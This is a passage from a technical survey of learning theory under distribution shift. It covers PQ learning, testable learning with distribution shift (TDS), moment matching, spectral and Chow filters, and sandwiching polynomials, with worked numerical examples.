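PQ learning is easy for parities, although agnostic learning seems to be hard for them. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in some fixed set are 1. If the training data contain 110 with label 1 and 011 with label 0, the label of their bitwise sum 101 must be 1 + 0 = 1. The label of 100 is not determined, because the parity of the first bit and the parity of the last two bits both fit the data but give 100 different labels. A PQ learner can therefore accept exactly the inputs that are sums of training inputs and compute their labels by solving linear equations, and these labels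 are always correct, whatever Q is.

It also rejects little of P. For an input that is not such a sum, half of the parities that fit the data give one label and half give the other. On average, these parities therefore err on at least half of the rejected part of P. With enough examples, every parity that fits the data has error at most ε/2, so the rejected part has probability at most ε.

Noisy labels make the linear equations inconsistent. If random noise flips a constant share of the labels, the best algorithm that Servedio lists takes time 2^O(d/log d), and several cryptographic systems depend on this problem being hard. Reliable learning also appears easier than agnostic learning for majority functions. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (Kanade and Thaler, 2014) gave a reliable learner for them whose running time is exponential only in about √d, while all agnostic learners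 known in 2021 took time exponential in d.

### Conjunctions and halfspaces

Conjunctions are easy to PAC-learn. The learner starts with the AND of all variables and their negations, then deletes whatever is false in some positive example. But PQ learning conjunctions is at least as hard as PAC learning DNF formulas, which are ORs of conjunctions. PAC learning DNF formulas has been an open problem since Leslie Valiant introduced the PAC model in 1984.

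The reduction uses reliable learning. Suppose that a DNF formula with ten terms labels the data and that half of the labels are positive. Each term is a conjunction with no false positives, because any input that satisfies a term satisfies the formula. At least one term covers a tenth of the positive examples, or 5% of all examples, so its error is at most 45%. A reliable learner for conjunctions must do almost as well, with an error of at most 45% + 2ε. This is only slightly better than a coin toss, but a standard method called boosting turns such a learner into an accurate one. Boosting runs the learner many times, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong, and combines the results.

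In PQ learning, the training inputs satisfy none of the ten terms, and each test input satisfies at least one. All training labels are negative, so each of the ten terms could be the true f. The learner cannot safely predict "negative" on any large group of test inputs, yet it must accept nearly all training inputs. To meet both constraints, it has to separate the formula's positive inputs from its negative ones.

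The same argument works for halfspaces. The inputs outside an intersection of k halfspaces form a union of k halfspaces, which take the place of the terms. In the version by Klivans and colleagues, who extended the result to whole-set rejection, a learner for halfspaces with accuracy ε would yield a PAC learner for intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces. They add that requiring a margin, so that no input lies very close to the hyperplane, does not remove the difficulty, because conjunctions are already hard and are halfspaces with a reasonably large margin.

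### What kind of hardness this is

These results show that a fast PQ learner would solve problems that researchers have worked on for decades without success. They don't prove outright that PQ learning takes more than polynomial time. Such a proof is out of reach for now, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP. For DNF formulas of polynomial size, the best running time in Servedio's survey is exponential in about the cube root of d. For intersections of two halfspaces, *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (2026) gave the first algorithm that beats time exponential in d, but its exponent still grows like √d, up to logarithmic factors. Faster algorithms exist when there is a margin, but *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) showed that they can hardly be improved unless certain cryptographic assumptions are false.

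There is also evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. A random k-SAT formula is an AND of many random ORs of k variables each, and with enough ORs it almost certainly has no solution. If no efficient algorithm can tell such formulas from solvable ones, then no polynomial-time algorithm can PAC-learn DNF formulas whose number of terms grows faster than log d. Assumptions of this type can fail. Servedio recounts that researchers based hardness results on one in 2014 and that an efficient algorithm soon disproved it. The k-SAT assumption is weaker and more standard than that one.

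The evidence from DNF formulas covers more learners than the NP-hardness of Rejectron's search does, because it applies to learners that output any kind of classifier a computer can evaluate efficiently. The NP-hardness result applies only to algorithms that must output a halfspace, so another kind of classifier might be easier to find.

These hardness results all depend on P being arbitrary. In the reduction from DNF formulas, P is a distribution over the inputs that the formula labels negative, and boosting changes the distribution in every round. DNF formulas are much easier to learn if the inputs are uniform over all bit strings. A term with 30 variables is true with probability 2⁻³⁰, so the learner can ignore long terms, and the running time drops to d^O(log(d/ε)).

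Rejectron and Slice-and-Dice are not necessarily fast even when P is well-behaved. Both give their oracle a mixture of training and test points, and because Q is arbitrary, the mixture is too, even if P is Gaussian. The efficient algorithms for Gaussian training data do not use such an oracle.

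## Rejecting a whole test set: testable learning with distribution shift

To get fast algorithms, Klivans and colleagues changed the problem by fixing the training distribution P, for example to a Gaussian, and letting the learner reject only the test set as a whole. They introduced this model, TDS learning, in 2023 and published it in 2024 at COLT, a conference on learning theory.

### The definition

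A TDS learner receives the same data as a PQ learner, a labelled sample from P and an unlabelled sample from Q. It outputs either "reject", or "accept" together with a classifier h. In the realizable setting, it must meet two conditions for every f in the class C:

- **Soundness:** for every Q, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner either rejects or outputs a classifier with err_Q(h) ≤ ε.
- **Completeness:** if Q = P, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

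With noisy labels, the permitted error also includes a multiple of the joint error λ.

A learner can be sound by always rejecting or complete by always accepting, but neither strategy achieves both. In the earlier blood-value example, where A's values run from 0 to 5 and B's from 6 to 10, a sound learner must reject with probability at least 1 − 2δ, because no classifier does well under both of the rules that fit the data.

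Soundness limits how often the learner accepts and is wrong, but not how often it is wrong when it accepts. If δ is 1% and the learner rejects some difficult Q 99% of the time, its classifier may be useless every time it accepts.

A smaller δ makes such cases rarer. An ordinary learner can reduce δ by running several times and keeping the classifier that does best on fresh labelled examples, but a TDS learner has no labels from Q to compare classifiers with. Klivans and colleagues therefore run the TDS learner repeatedly on fresh samples, reject if most runs reject, and otherwise let the classifiers from the accepting runs vote. The number of runs grows only with log(1/(εδ)), but the error bound rises from ε to 4ε. The vote may be wrong on bad points, which are those that a typical successful run mislabels with probability above 1/3. Successful runs have error at most ε, so bad points have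 probability at most 3ε. On all other points, each vote is more likely right than wrong, and with enough votes the majority adds at most another ε to the error.

### What the definition leaves open

A standard statistical test of whether P equals Q should flag any difference it can detect. A TDS learner must accept the test set when Q equals P and reject it when its classifier would do badly on Q. In all other cases it may do either.

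So it may reject any Q that differs from P, even if only one record in a million has changed. It may also accept a Q that is very far from P. Suppose A's blood values are uniform between 0 and 5, all labeled "negative", and B's values all lie between 1 and 2. C consists of the rules "positive from t upward". The total variation distance is 0.8, but every rule that fits A's data labels all of B's patients negative, so the learner can accept Q and make no errors.

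The definition also doesn't require the learner to explain a rejection, so Hospital B does not find out which records caused it or whether h would have been wrong on them.

The discrepancy bound from domain adaptation gives a TDS learner. It fits h to the training data, computes the discrepancy between the training and test samples, and accepts if this is at most about ε. In the realizable setting, h has error of order ε on every accepted test set. This learner needs few examples, but computing the discrepancy takes too long. The hard part is finding a fast test that still accepts test sets drawn from P.

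### Halfspaces through the origin

Such a test exists for halfspaces whose hyperplane passes through the origin, if P is a standard Gaussian. Suppose that each patient record x consists of d = 100 measurements, which under P are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of v·x, a weighted sum of the measurements, where the vector v has length 1 and is unknown. The learner by Klivans and colleagues works as follows:

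1. Find a vector v̂ of length 1 whose halfspace fits all the training examples.
2. Compute a bound r on the angle between v̂ and v.
3. Let D be the disagreement region, the set of all x on which two halfspaces within an angle r of v̂ give different labels.
4. Reject if more than a share 3ε/4 of the test points fall in D. Otherwise accept and output the halfspace of v̂.

Step 2 relies on the Gaussian. Under P, two halfspaces through the origin whose vectors form an angle θ disagree with probability θ/π, so a small error means a small angle. If v̂ has an error of at most 0.064%, then r is 0.002 radians, or about a tenth of a degree. Reaching that error takes about 160,000 training examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

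The region D consists of the points within an angle r of the hyperplane of v̂, so the learner can check each point by dividing v̂·x by the length of x. In 100 dimensions, most Gaussian points lie close to any given hyperplane, at a typical angle of 1/√d = 0.1 radians. The probability of D under P is about 0.8·r·√d, which is 1.6% here. This is 25 times the error of v̂, and the factor grows with √d, so the learner needs a more accurate v̂ than it would without a shift. The theorem requires about (d/ε)^1.5 training examples, up to constants and logarithms.

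With ε = 5%, the learner rejects if D contains more than 3.75% of the test points. Completeness holds because a test set from P has only about 1.6% of its points in D. Soundness holds because v lies within the angle r of v̂. All the halfspaces that could be correct give the same label outside D, so the learner can be wrong only inside D, which contains at most 3.75% of an accepted test set. The remaining 1.25%, or ε/4, allows for the difference between the test sample and Q.

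The region D depends only on the training data. It can therefore also serve as a selector, which rejects the points in D and accepts all others:

| Test set | Share in D | Whole-set learner | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from P | 1.6% | accepts | rejects 1.6% |
| Drawn from P, with all values multiplied by ten | 1.6% | accepts | rejects 1.6% |
| Copies of one record far from the hyperplane | 0% | accepts | rejects nothing |
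| 90% from P, 10% very close to the hyperplane | 11.4% | rejects everything | rejects 11.4% |

The second and third test sets have a total variation distance of almost 1 from P, and the learner accepts both. In the fourth, it withholds predictions for the 88.6% of records whose labels it can determine.

The selector is a PQ learner that needs no test data. Its rejection rate η is 1.6%, and once v̂ is accurate enough, it makes no errors on accepted points for any Q. An adversary therefore gains nothing from knowing the accepted set, unlike with Rejectron. Klivans and colleagues (2026) use a selector of the same form, and their learner finds v̂ by asking for the labels of points it chooses.

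"Reliable and probably useful" learning, which also allows no errors on accepted points, fails even for rectangles. It succeeds here because Gaussian training data determine the hyperplane's direction very precisely.

### Hyperplanes away from the origin

The method fails once the hyperplane can lie anywhere. Suppose x is positive if v·x is at least τ, where both v and τ are unknown. Let τ be 10, again with d = 100. Under P, an example is positive with probability about 10⁻²³, so the learner sees only negative examples and learns nothing about v. Any x of length 10 or more could be positive, because some halfspace with threshold 10 contains it. The disagreement region therefore has probability about 1/2 under P, and a learner that used it would reject even a test set drawn from P. To avoid this, the learner would need a number of training examples exponential in d.

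For such cases Klivans and colleagues use a property of the test set as a whole. Suppose that a million training examples are all negative. Under P, about 32 in a million records have v·x above 4, so τ is almost certainly larger than 4. Suppose also that the average of (v·x)⁴ over the test set is close to 3, its value under P. Each record with v·x ≥ 4 adds at least 4⁴ = 256 to the sum, so these records make up at most about 3/256, or 1.2%, of the test set. The learner can accept the test set and answer "negative" everywhere, with an error of at most about 1.2%.

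Since v is unknown, this average must be close to 3 in every direction. The learner can verify this by checking the averages of all products of four measurements, because (v·x)⁴ is a weighted sum of such products. Any one long record could be positive, but no single halfspace can make many of them positive at once. The disagreement region doesn't capture this limit because it is defined one point at a time.

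The full learner uses the disagreement region if both labels are common enough in the training data to estimate v and τ. Otherwise, it checks averages of products of up to about log(1/ε) measurements. Its running time, d^O(log(1/ε)), is more than polynomial. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) gave evidence that a more than polynomial running time is unavoidable. It showed that no polynomial-time statistical-query algorithm, meaning one that uses the data only through estimated averages, can TDS-learn even a single halfspace under a Gaussian P unless both labels are sufficiently common in training.

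### Comparing moments

The same idea leads to a learner for many other classes, including decision trees and intersections of halfspaces. A moment is the average of a product of coordinates, such as x₁²x₃, and its degree is the number of factors, here 3. For a chosen k, the learner does the following:

1. Compute all moments of the test set up to degree 2k.
2. Reject if any of them differs from the corresponding moment of P by more than a small tolerance.
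3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial p of degree k to the training labels, written as +1 and −1, by least squares.
4. Accept, and predict the sign of p(x).

If the test set's moments match those of P, two polynomials that are close under P are also close on the test set. For example, the squared difference of 2x and x + 1 is (x − 1)² = x² − 2x + 1. Under a standard Gaussian, x has mean 0 and x² has mean 1, so the average squared difference is 2, and it is also 2 on any test set with these two moments. In general, the squared difference of two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree 2k, and its average depends only on moments up to that degree. To extend this from polynomials to the true labels, the proof uses sandwiching polynomials, which bound f from above and below and are close to each other under P.

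A test set can pass step 2 without resembling P. For example, if one sixth of the values are −√3, two thirds are 0 and one sixth are √3, all moments up to degree 4 equal those of a standard Gaussian, although the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1.

A tiny change can also make a test set fail. The fourth moment of a standard Gaussian is 3. Suppose that 0.1% of B's records contain a typing error and show the value 20, while the other 99.9% still follow P. The fourth moment is then

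0.999 · 3 + 0.001 · 20⁴ = 2.997 + 160 ≈ 163.

A single wrong record can make the learner reject the whole test set. For example, in a sample of 10,000 values from P, the fourth moment is usually within about 0.2 of 3, but replacing one value with 20 raises it to about 19.

This rejection is unnecessary. The total variation distance is only 0.1%, and for any h

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + TV(P, Q),

because "h(x) ≠ f(x)" is an event like any other. The typing errors can therefore raise the test error by at most 0.1 percentage points. The test reacts so strongly because it controls squared differences between polynomials. At x = 20, two polynomials that differ by x² have a squared difference of 160,000, whereas a wrong label counts as only one error.

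The test is even stricter in high dimensions. The tolerance in the proof is at most ε/(100·d^(4k)), which is below 10⁻¹⁹ for d = 100, k = 2 and ε = 5%. Estimating a moment this precisely would take more than 10³⁸ test points. Although the running time is polynomial in d for a fixed k, the theorem has no direct practical use at these values.

### Would the learner ever accept a real test set?

Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, object that existing TDS learners are impractical because they reject entire test sets over tiny shifts. They note that matching moments up to degree k can lead to rejection at a total variation distance of only ε/d^O(k). No two hospitals have exactly the same distribution of patients, so such a learner would reject almost every test set B could submit. Completeness would not help B, because it guarantees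 acceptance only when Q is exactly P.

The definition doesn't require a learner to accept shifted test sets, but some learners do. For halfspaces through the origin, Klivans and colleagues describe a learner that handles noisy labels and can be made to accept whenever Q is isotropic and log-concave. Isotropic means that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Log-concave means that the logarithm of the density is a concave function, as for a Gaussian or a uniform distribution over a cube. With d = 100, a Gaussian point lands inside the isotropic cube with probability about 0.02%, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is above 99.9%. This learner still accepts test sets from the cube, and its error guarantee holds there.

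Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended this to "universal" learners, which succeed for large classes of test distributions at once. They replaced the discrepancy with a localized version that compares functions in C only with the classifier the learner is about to output. Unlike the full discrepancy, this version can be tested efficiently in many cases.

The reply defends the definition but not the moment-matching learner, which would still reject B's records because of one typing error. Accepting cubes is a property of one particular algorithm, and an algorithm that accepts nothing except P satisfies the definition just as well. Later work has often kept this weak requirement. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends TDS learning to networks that predict numbers instead of labels, and its learner again need not accept unless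 the training and test inputs follow the same distribution. For training data without a fixed bound, this learner too matches moments, to certify that test inputs rarely lie far from the origin, where its polynomial approximation of the network is inaccurate. Goel and colleagues instead required the learner to accept every Q within a fixed total variation distance of P.

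## Filtering test points with low-degree polynomials

If one typing error makes a moment-matching learner reject all of B's records, the obvious remedy is to delete the bad record and keep the rest. In 2024, Goel and colleagues used this idea to build the first efficient PQ learners for several standard classes when P is a fixed distribution such as a Gaussian. Before then, every known PQ learner for general halfspaces under a Gaussian P took time exponential in some power of d.

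Deleting records until the moments match would not work, because it is unclear how to find the right records efficiently and sometimes no suitable subset exists. Suppose half of A's patients are women, all of B's patients are women, and the two groups of women are otherwise alike. A PQ learner may reject only a small fraction of P, so it must accept nearly all the women. B's accepted records are therefore still all women, whatever the learner deletes. This shift is harmless, though, because A's data cover women well, so the average of any non-negative quantity is at most twice as large under Q as under P.

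Goel and colleagues therefore require a one-sided bound. For every low-degree polynomial p, the average of p² over the accepted part of Q must be at most a fixed multiple of its average under P.

### Sandwiching polynomials

Such a bound concerns polynomials, but the functions in C are usually not polynomials. An ordinary approximation does not close this gap. A polynomial can be close to f on average under P and far from f on inputs that are rare under P, and Q may consist of exactly those inputs. The proofs use a pair of polynomials with

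p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x

that are close to each other on average under P. Because the inequalities hold everywhere, f must be close to both polynomials wherever these are close to each other, including on Q. The learner never computes the pair, which only has to exist.

E_P and E_Q denote averages under P and Q. There are two ways to measure closeness. L1 sandwiching limits the average gap, E_P[p_up − p_down], and L2 sandwiching limits the average squared gap, E_P[(p_up − p_down)²]. A small average squared gap implies a small average gap, but the converse does not hold.

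For example, let P be a standard Gaussian on a line, and let f(x) be 1 if x is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. The constant 0 is never above f. For every even number j, the polynomial (x/4)^j is never below f, since it is never negative and is at least 1 from x = 4 upward. The gap between the two is (x/4)^j itself:

| Upper polynomial | Average gap | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| (x/4)⁴ | 1.2% | 0.16% |
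| (x/4)⁸ | 0.16% | 0.047% |
| (x/4)¹² | 0.062% | 0.11% |
| (x/4)²⁰ | 0.060% | 26% |

At degree 20, the average gap is tiny and the average squared gap is huge. Values of x around 6 almost never occur under P, but the gap there is so large that its square dominates the average squared gap.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026), in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, give a general construction. To build the upper polynomial, they replace the jump of f at its boundary with a ramp that starts a short distance before the boundary. The new function is never below f and differs from it only near the boundary, where P puts little probability. They then take a polynomial that stays close to this function inside a large ball. Outside the ball this polynomial could take any value, so they add a second polynomial that is almost 0 near the centre and outweighs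 the first one outside the ball.

The sandwiching degree of C is the smallest degree that works for every function in C. It largely determines the running time, because d coordinates have roughly d^k products of degree up to k.

### The spectral filter

The algorithm of Goel and colleagues receives a sample from P, a sample from Q, a degree k and a number α between 0 and 1 that controls how cautiously it deletes points:

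1. Estimate the average square of every polynomial of degree at most k under P. From here on, consider only polynomials for which this average is at most 1.
2. Delete every test point at which the square of some such polynomial exceeds a very large bound, B = 4d^(3k)/ε.
3. Find the polynomial p with the largest average square on the test set, counting deleted points as 0.
4. If this average is at most about 50/α, stop.
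5. Otherwise, find the lowest threshold τ at which the remaining test points with p(x)² > τ are at least 10/α times as frequent as P predicts. Delete these points and return to step 3.

The selector stores all the polynomials and thresholds. It rejects any new input that fails the test in step 2 or exceeds the threshold of any round.

Step 3 is a standard calculation, even though there are infinitely many candidate polynomials. The average square of p, whether over the test points or under P, is a quadratic function of p's coefficients. Maximising one of these functions while limiting the other amounts to finding the leading eigenvector of a matrix, which is why Goel and colleagues call the method spectral. The calculation is equally easy for every set of test points, unlike Rejectron's search for a rival in C.

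Suppose each record has d = 100 measurements, P is a standard Gaussian, k = 2 and α = 5%. In 5% of B's records, a typing error has set the first measurement x₁ to 20. The polynomial (x₁² − 1)/√2 has an average square of 1 under P. At x₁ = 20 its square is about 79,600, so its average square on the test set is about 4,000. This is above 50/α = 1,000, so the filter continues.

The polynomial chosen in step 3 is nearly this one, so the filter flags records in which x₁ is far from 0. It keeps lowering the threshold as long as the flagged records are at least 200 times as frequent in the test set as under P. The resulting cut-off is about ±3.7, and 5.02% of the test records lie beyond it, compared with 0.025% of P. The filter deletes all the wrong records and about one in 4,000 of the correct ones.

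If only 0.1% of the records contain the error, the average square is about 81. The filter then stops immediately and accepts every record, including the wrong ones, which are too few to do much harm.

### What the filter guarantees

Write g(x) = 1 if the selector accepts x and g(x) = 0 if it rejects x. With probability at least 1 − δ, the selector satisfies

E_Q[p(x)²·g(x)] ≤ (200/α)·E_P[p(x)²] for every polynomial p of degree at most k

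and

Pr_P[g(x) = 0] ≤ α·TV(P, Q) + ε/2.

The theorem requires that low-degree polynomials rarely take values far above their average under P. Gaussians, all other log-concave distributions and the uniform distribution over bit strings have this property.

The bound on squares follows from the stopping rule, with some room for sampling error. The bound on rejections follows from step 5. In every round, the share of P that the filter gives up is at most α/10 times the share of test points it deletes. Adding up the rounds, and leaving aside step 2 and sampling error,

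Pr_P[g(x) = 0] ≤ (α/10)·Pr_Q[g(x) = 0] ≤ (α/10)·(Pr_P[g(x) = 0] + TV(P, Q)).

Solving for Pr_P[g(x) = 0] shows that it is less than α·TV(P, Q). A learner can therefore keep the rejection rate at or below η for any Q by setting both α and ε to η/2. A smaller α weakens the bound on squares.

Step 5 always finds a threshold. Because p² is non-negative, its average is the area under the curve that shows, for each τ, the share of points where p² exceeds τ. If the curve for the test points stayed below 10/α times the curve for P at every τ, the average of p² on the test points would be at most a small multiple of 10/α, and the filter would already have stopped.

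Each round deletes at least one point, so the loop must end. But a limit that grows with the number of test points is not good enough, because a selector built from too many tests could overfit, as with Rejectron. Goel and colleagues prove a limit that does not depend on the sample size. They choose m polynomials, where m is the number of products of degree up to k, that are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1 under P, and track the sum of their average squares on the remaining test points. Three facts bound the number of rounds:

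- The sum is at most B·m after step 2.
- The winner of step 3 accounts for at least 1/m of the sum, and the deletion cuts its average square by more than half. Each round therefore shrinks the sum by a factor of at least 1 − 1/(2m).
- The sum is above 1 as long as the loop continues.

The number of rounds is therefore at most about 2m·ln(B·m). For d = 100, k = 2 and ε = 5%, m is 5,151 and the limit is about 400,000 rounds, however many test points there are.

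The filter also works on a test set that an adversary has tampered with. If M of the N test points are planted, it deletes at most αM + εN/2 genuine points. For example, with 2,000 planted points among 10,000, α = 5% and ε = 1%, it deletes at most 150 genuine points.

Goel and colleagues adapted the method from a 2018 filter by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart for removing corrupted examples from training data. That filter assumes that outliers are a limited share of the data, whereas Q may consist entirely of outliers. Its bound on squares also grows with the degree k, while the newer method's factor of 200/α does not depend on k. Since higher accuracy requires a higher degree, the older guarantee can become too weak to be useful when the learner needs high accuracy.

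### Why a bound on squares is enough

The PQ learner runs the filter once to obtain the selector. Like the moment-matching learner, it classifies points by the sign of a degree-k polynomial p̂, fitted by least squares to training labels of +1 and −1. The fit uses only data from P, so it remains to show that the classifier also works on the accepted part of Q.

If the sign of p̂(x) differs from f(x), then p̂(x) and f(x) are at least 1 apart. In the realizable setting, the error on accepted points is therefore at most

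E_Q[(f − p̂)²·g].

The filter's guarantee does not apply to this directly, because f is not a polynomial. But f lies between p_down and p_up, so

(f − p̂)² ≤ 2(f − p_down)² + 2(p_down − p̂)² ≤ 2(p_up − p_down)² + 2(p_down − p̂)².

Both terms on the right are now squares of polynomials of degree k. On the accepted part of Q, their averages are at most 200/α times their averages under P. Under P, the first average is small by L2 sandwiching. The second is small because p_down and p̂ are both close to the labels. Sandwiching guarantees this for p_down, and p̂ fits the labels at least as well as p_down because it is the least-squares fit.

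The factor 200/α makes this demanding. For a rejection rate of η = 10%, α is 5% and the factor is 4,000. If we add up the terms and ignore sampling error, an error of ε = 5% requires an average squared gap of about one millionth. In general, the squared gap must be of order ε·η. Noisy labels add a term of order λ/η to the error bound.

### Halfspaces far from the origin

Sandwiching polynomials for a single halfspace need a degree that grows like a power of 1/ε. Goel and colleagues avoid these polynomials in the realizable setting with a Gaussian P. If both labels are common enough in the training data, their learner estimates the hyperplane and rejects only the inputs on which nearby halfspaces disagree, as described for whole-set learning.

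The difficult case is a hyperplane so far from the origin that nearly all training labels are the same. Suppose that x is positive if v·x ≥ τ, for an unknown direction v, and that 100 million training examples are all negative. Under P, v·x exceeds 5 with a probability of about 3 in ten million, so τ is almost certainly above 5. The learner answers "negative" everywhere. It then errs on an accepted test point only if v·x > 5, and each such point adds at least 5^(2k) to the sum of (v·x)^(2k). Therefore

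Pr_Q[v·x > 5 and g(x) = 1] ≤ E_Q[(v·x)^(2k)·g(x)] / 5^(2k) ≤ (200/α)·E_P[(v·x)^(2k)] / 5^(2k).

The last inequality is the filter's guarantee for the polynomial (v·x)^k, and it holds for every direction v. With 200/α = 4,000 again, degree k = 2 gives a useless bound of 19, while k = 10 gives 2.7%. The degree must be high enough to offset the factor 4,000, and in general k of order log(1/ε) is enough.

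The filter keeps records far from the origin if they point in many different directions. If a tenth of B's records lie at distance 10 in the same direction v, the average of (v·x)²⁰ is billions of times its value under P, so the filter deletes those records.

### Running times for fixed P

The theorems of Goel and colleagues give the following running times for these classes when the error and the rejection rate are both at most ε, apart from the terms that noisy labels add. The symbol Õ hides logarithmic factors.

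| Class | Training distribution | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, realizable | Gaussian | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Halfspaces, noisy labels | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε⁴) |
| Decision trees of size s | uniform bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

For any fixed ε, ℓ and s, these times are polynomial in d, but the exponents are far too large for practical use. With k = 10, as in the last example, and d = 100, the filter would have to handle about 5 × 10¹³ products of coordinates. The factor 1/ε⁴ appears because the squared gap must be of order ε·η, which is ε² here, and the known sandwiching degree for intersections grows with the inverse square of that squared gap.

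Lower-degree sandwiching polynomials directly give faster learners. Klivans and colleagues lowered the degree needed for a fixed accuracy under a Gaussian from order ℓ⁶ to Õ(ℓ³) for intersections of ℓ halfspaces, and from exponential in ℓ to Õ(ℓ⁵) for arbitrary functions of ℓ halfspaces. These bounds hold for L2 sandwiching as well as L1, so the spectral filter can use them.

### From squares to averages

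If P is uniform over bit strings, a DNF formula with s terms has L1 sandwiching polynomials whose degree is polynomial in log s, but the best known L2 sandwiching polynomials have a much higher degree, about √s. Braverman proved the L1 bound in 2008 for all constant-depth circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers. A DNF formula is a circuit with two layers, one of ANDs and one with a single OR.

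A filter that controls averages instead of squares already existed for another problem. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies training data to which an adversary has added false examples, sometimes more than there are genuine ones. One added point far from the origin can ruin a polynomial fit, because polynomials take very large values there. The paper's method, iterative polynomial filtering, takes the polynomials whose average absolute value under P is tiny and deletes points until each of these polynomials also has a small average on the remaining points. The loop resembles the spectral filter's. Each round picks the polynomial with the largest average and deletes the points where its value is above a threshold, chosen so that these points outnumber the number expected under P by a factor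 R.

With this filter, a small average gap between p_up and p_down under P remains small after filtering. This is enough in the contamination problem because the learner can fit a polynomial to the remaining labeled points. A PQ learner has no labels from Q, so it must use a classifier it learned on P. The filter does not guarantee that p̂ is close to p_down on the accepted part of Q. The average of p̂ − p_down can be 0 even when the two polynomials are far apart everywhere, because positive and negative differences cancel. The earlier proof used squares because they cannot cancel. Absolute values cannot cancel either, but the absolute value of a polynomial is generally not a polynomial.

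In March 2026, Klivans and colleagues still listed as an open question whether L1 sandwiching suffices for PQ learning. Two months later, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues proved in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) that it does. They avoid the cancellation by looking separately at the inputs the classifier labels positive and those it labels negative.

### Chow parameters

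Let h be a classifier with values 0 and 1. A Chow parameter of h is the average of h(x) times a product of coordinates, such as E_P[h(x)·x₁x₃]. It is a moment that includes only the inputs h labels positive. If the product is empty, the parameter is the probability that h labels an input positive. It is named after C. K. Chow, who used such averages in 1961 to characterise threshold functions.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues had already used Chow parameters for TDS learning in their 2024 work on discrepancy testing. Suppose C has L1 sandwiching polynomials, P and Q have nearly the same low-degree moments, and h has nearly the same low-degree Chow parameters under both. Then the test error of h is at most about λ + err_P(h). A whole-set learner can check whether the moments and Chow parameters nearly agree, and reject the test set if they don't.

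A pointwise learner cannot in general enforce the agreement by deleting points. In the 2026 paper's example, P is uniform between −1 and 1, Q is uniform between 0 and 1, and h labels every input from 0 upward positive. Under P, h labels half of the inputs positive. A selector that rejects little of P must accept nearly all inputs between 0 and 1, so it accepts nearly all of Q, and h labels all of those inputs positive.

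Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore replace agreement with a one-sided bound, as Goel and colleagues did for moments. For some factor R and every relevant non-negative polynomial p, they require, up to a small additive error,

E_Q[h·p·g] ≤ R·E_P[h·p] and E_Q[(1 − h)·p·g] ≤ R·E_P[(1 − h)·p].

In the example, R = 2 is enough without any deletions.

This bound carries the error of h over from P to the accepted part of Q. In the realizable setting, h errs where it predicts 1 and f is 0, or where it predicts 0 and f is 1. Since f ≤ p_up and 1 − f ≤ 1 − p_down, the error on accepted points is at most

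E_Q[h·(1 − p_down)·g] + E_Q[(1 − h)·p_up·g].

Both 1 − p_down and p_up are non-negative polynomials, so the sum is at most R times the same sum under P. Under P, replacing the two polynomials with 1 − f and f again changes each average by at most the average gap. The error on accepted points is therefore at most

R·(err_P(h) + 2·E_P[p_up − p_down]),

plus the small additive error. The proof uses no squares, so L1 sandwiching is enough.

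For an error of 5% and a rejection rate of 10%, the theorem requires an average gap of at most 0.0625%. In the example with the threshold at 4, the polynomial (x/4)¹² meets this requirement. The spectral filter needs an average squared gap of about one in a million, and no power of x/4 comes close to meeting that.

### Iterative Chow Filtering

The learner first fits a polynomial to the training labels, this time by minimising the average absolute difference, and turns it into a classifier h. It then filters the test points as follows:

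1. For each of the two labels, consider the polynomials p of degree at most k whose average square under P is bounded and whose absolute value is tiny on average under P when only inputs with that label under h count.
2. Delete every test point at which such a polynomial, for the label that h gives the point, exceeds a large bound in absolute value.
3. Find the label and the polynomial p for which the sum of p(x) over the remaining test points with that label is largest.
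4. If this sum, divided by the size of the original test sample, is below a small limit, stop.
5. Otherwise, find the lowest threshold τ at which the remaining test points with this label and |p(x)| > τ make up at least R times the share that P predicts, plus a small margin Δ. Delete them and return to step 3.

Step 3 is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve in time polynomial in d^k and the sample sizes. The loop runs for at most 1/Δ rounds, since each round deletes at least a fraction Δ of the original test sample. The selector's rejection rate is at most about 1/R, because the points it deletes are at least R times as frequent in the test sample as under P. For a rejection rate of η, the learner sets R to about 1/η.

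Even a constant polynomial can reveal a problem. Suppose that R = 10 and h predicts "positive" for 0.1% of P and 10% of Q. All of these predictions might be wrong, which would add only 0.1% to the error under P but 10% to the error under Q. The Chow filter cannot stop until the accepted points that h labels positive make up at most about 10 · 0.1% = 1% of Q. The spectral filter cannot run this test because it doesn't use h. Its selector depends only on the inputs, like URejectron's, whereas the Chow filter's selector also depends on the training labels through h, like Rejectron's.

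Much of this procedure comes from the iterative polynomial filtering of Klivans and colleagues. Both methods compare the test points with a reference sample from P, search only polynomials with a tiny average absolute value, and use the same kind of threshold with a factor R and a margin Δ. Both also assume that P is hypercontractive, which means that for a low-degree polynomial p, the average of |p| under P limits the averages of its higher powers. If the average of |p| is small, p therefore cannot take extreme values too often. Gaussians and other log-concave distributions are hypercontractive, as are distributions over bit strings with independent bits.

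The 2026 paper adds the split by predicted label. Its method also outputs a selector for fresh inputs, whereas the earlier method only had to clean a given data set. The limit of 1/Δ rounds matters for such a selector because it does not depend on the number of test points.

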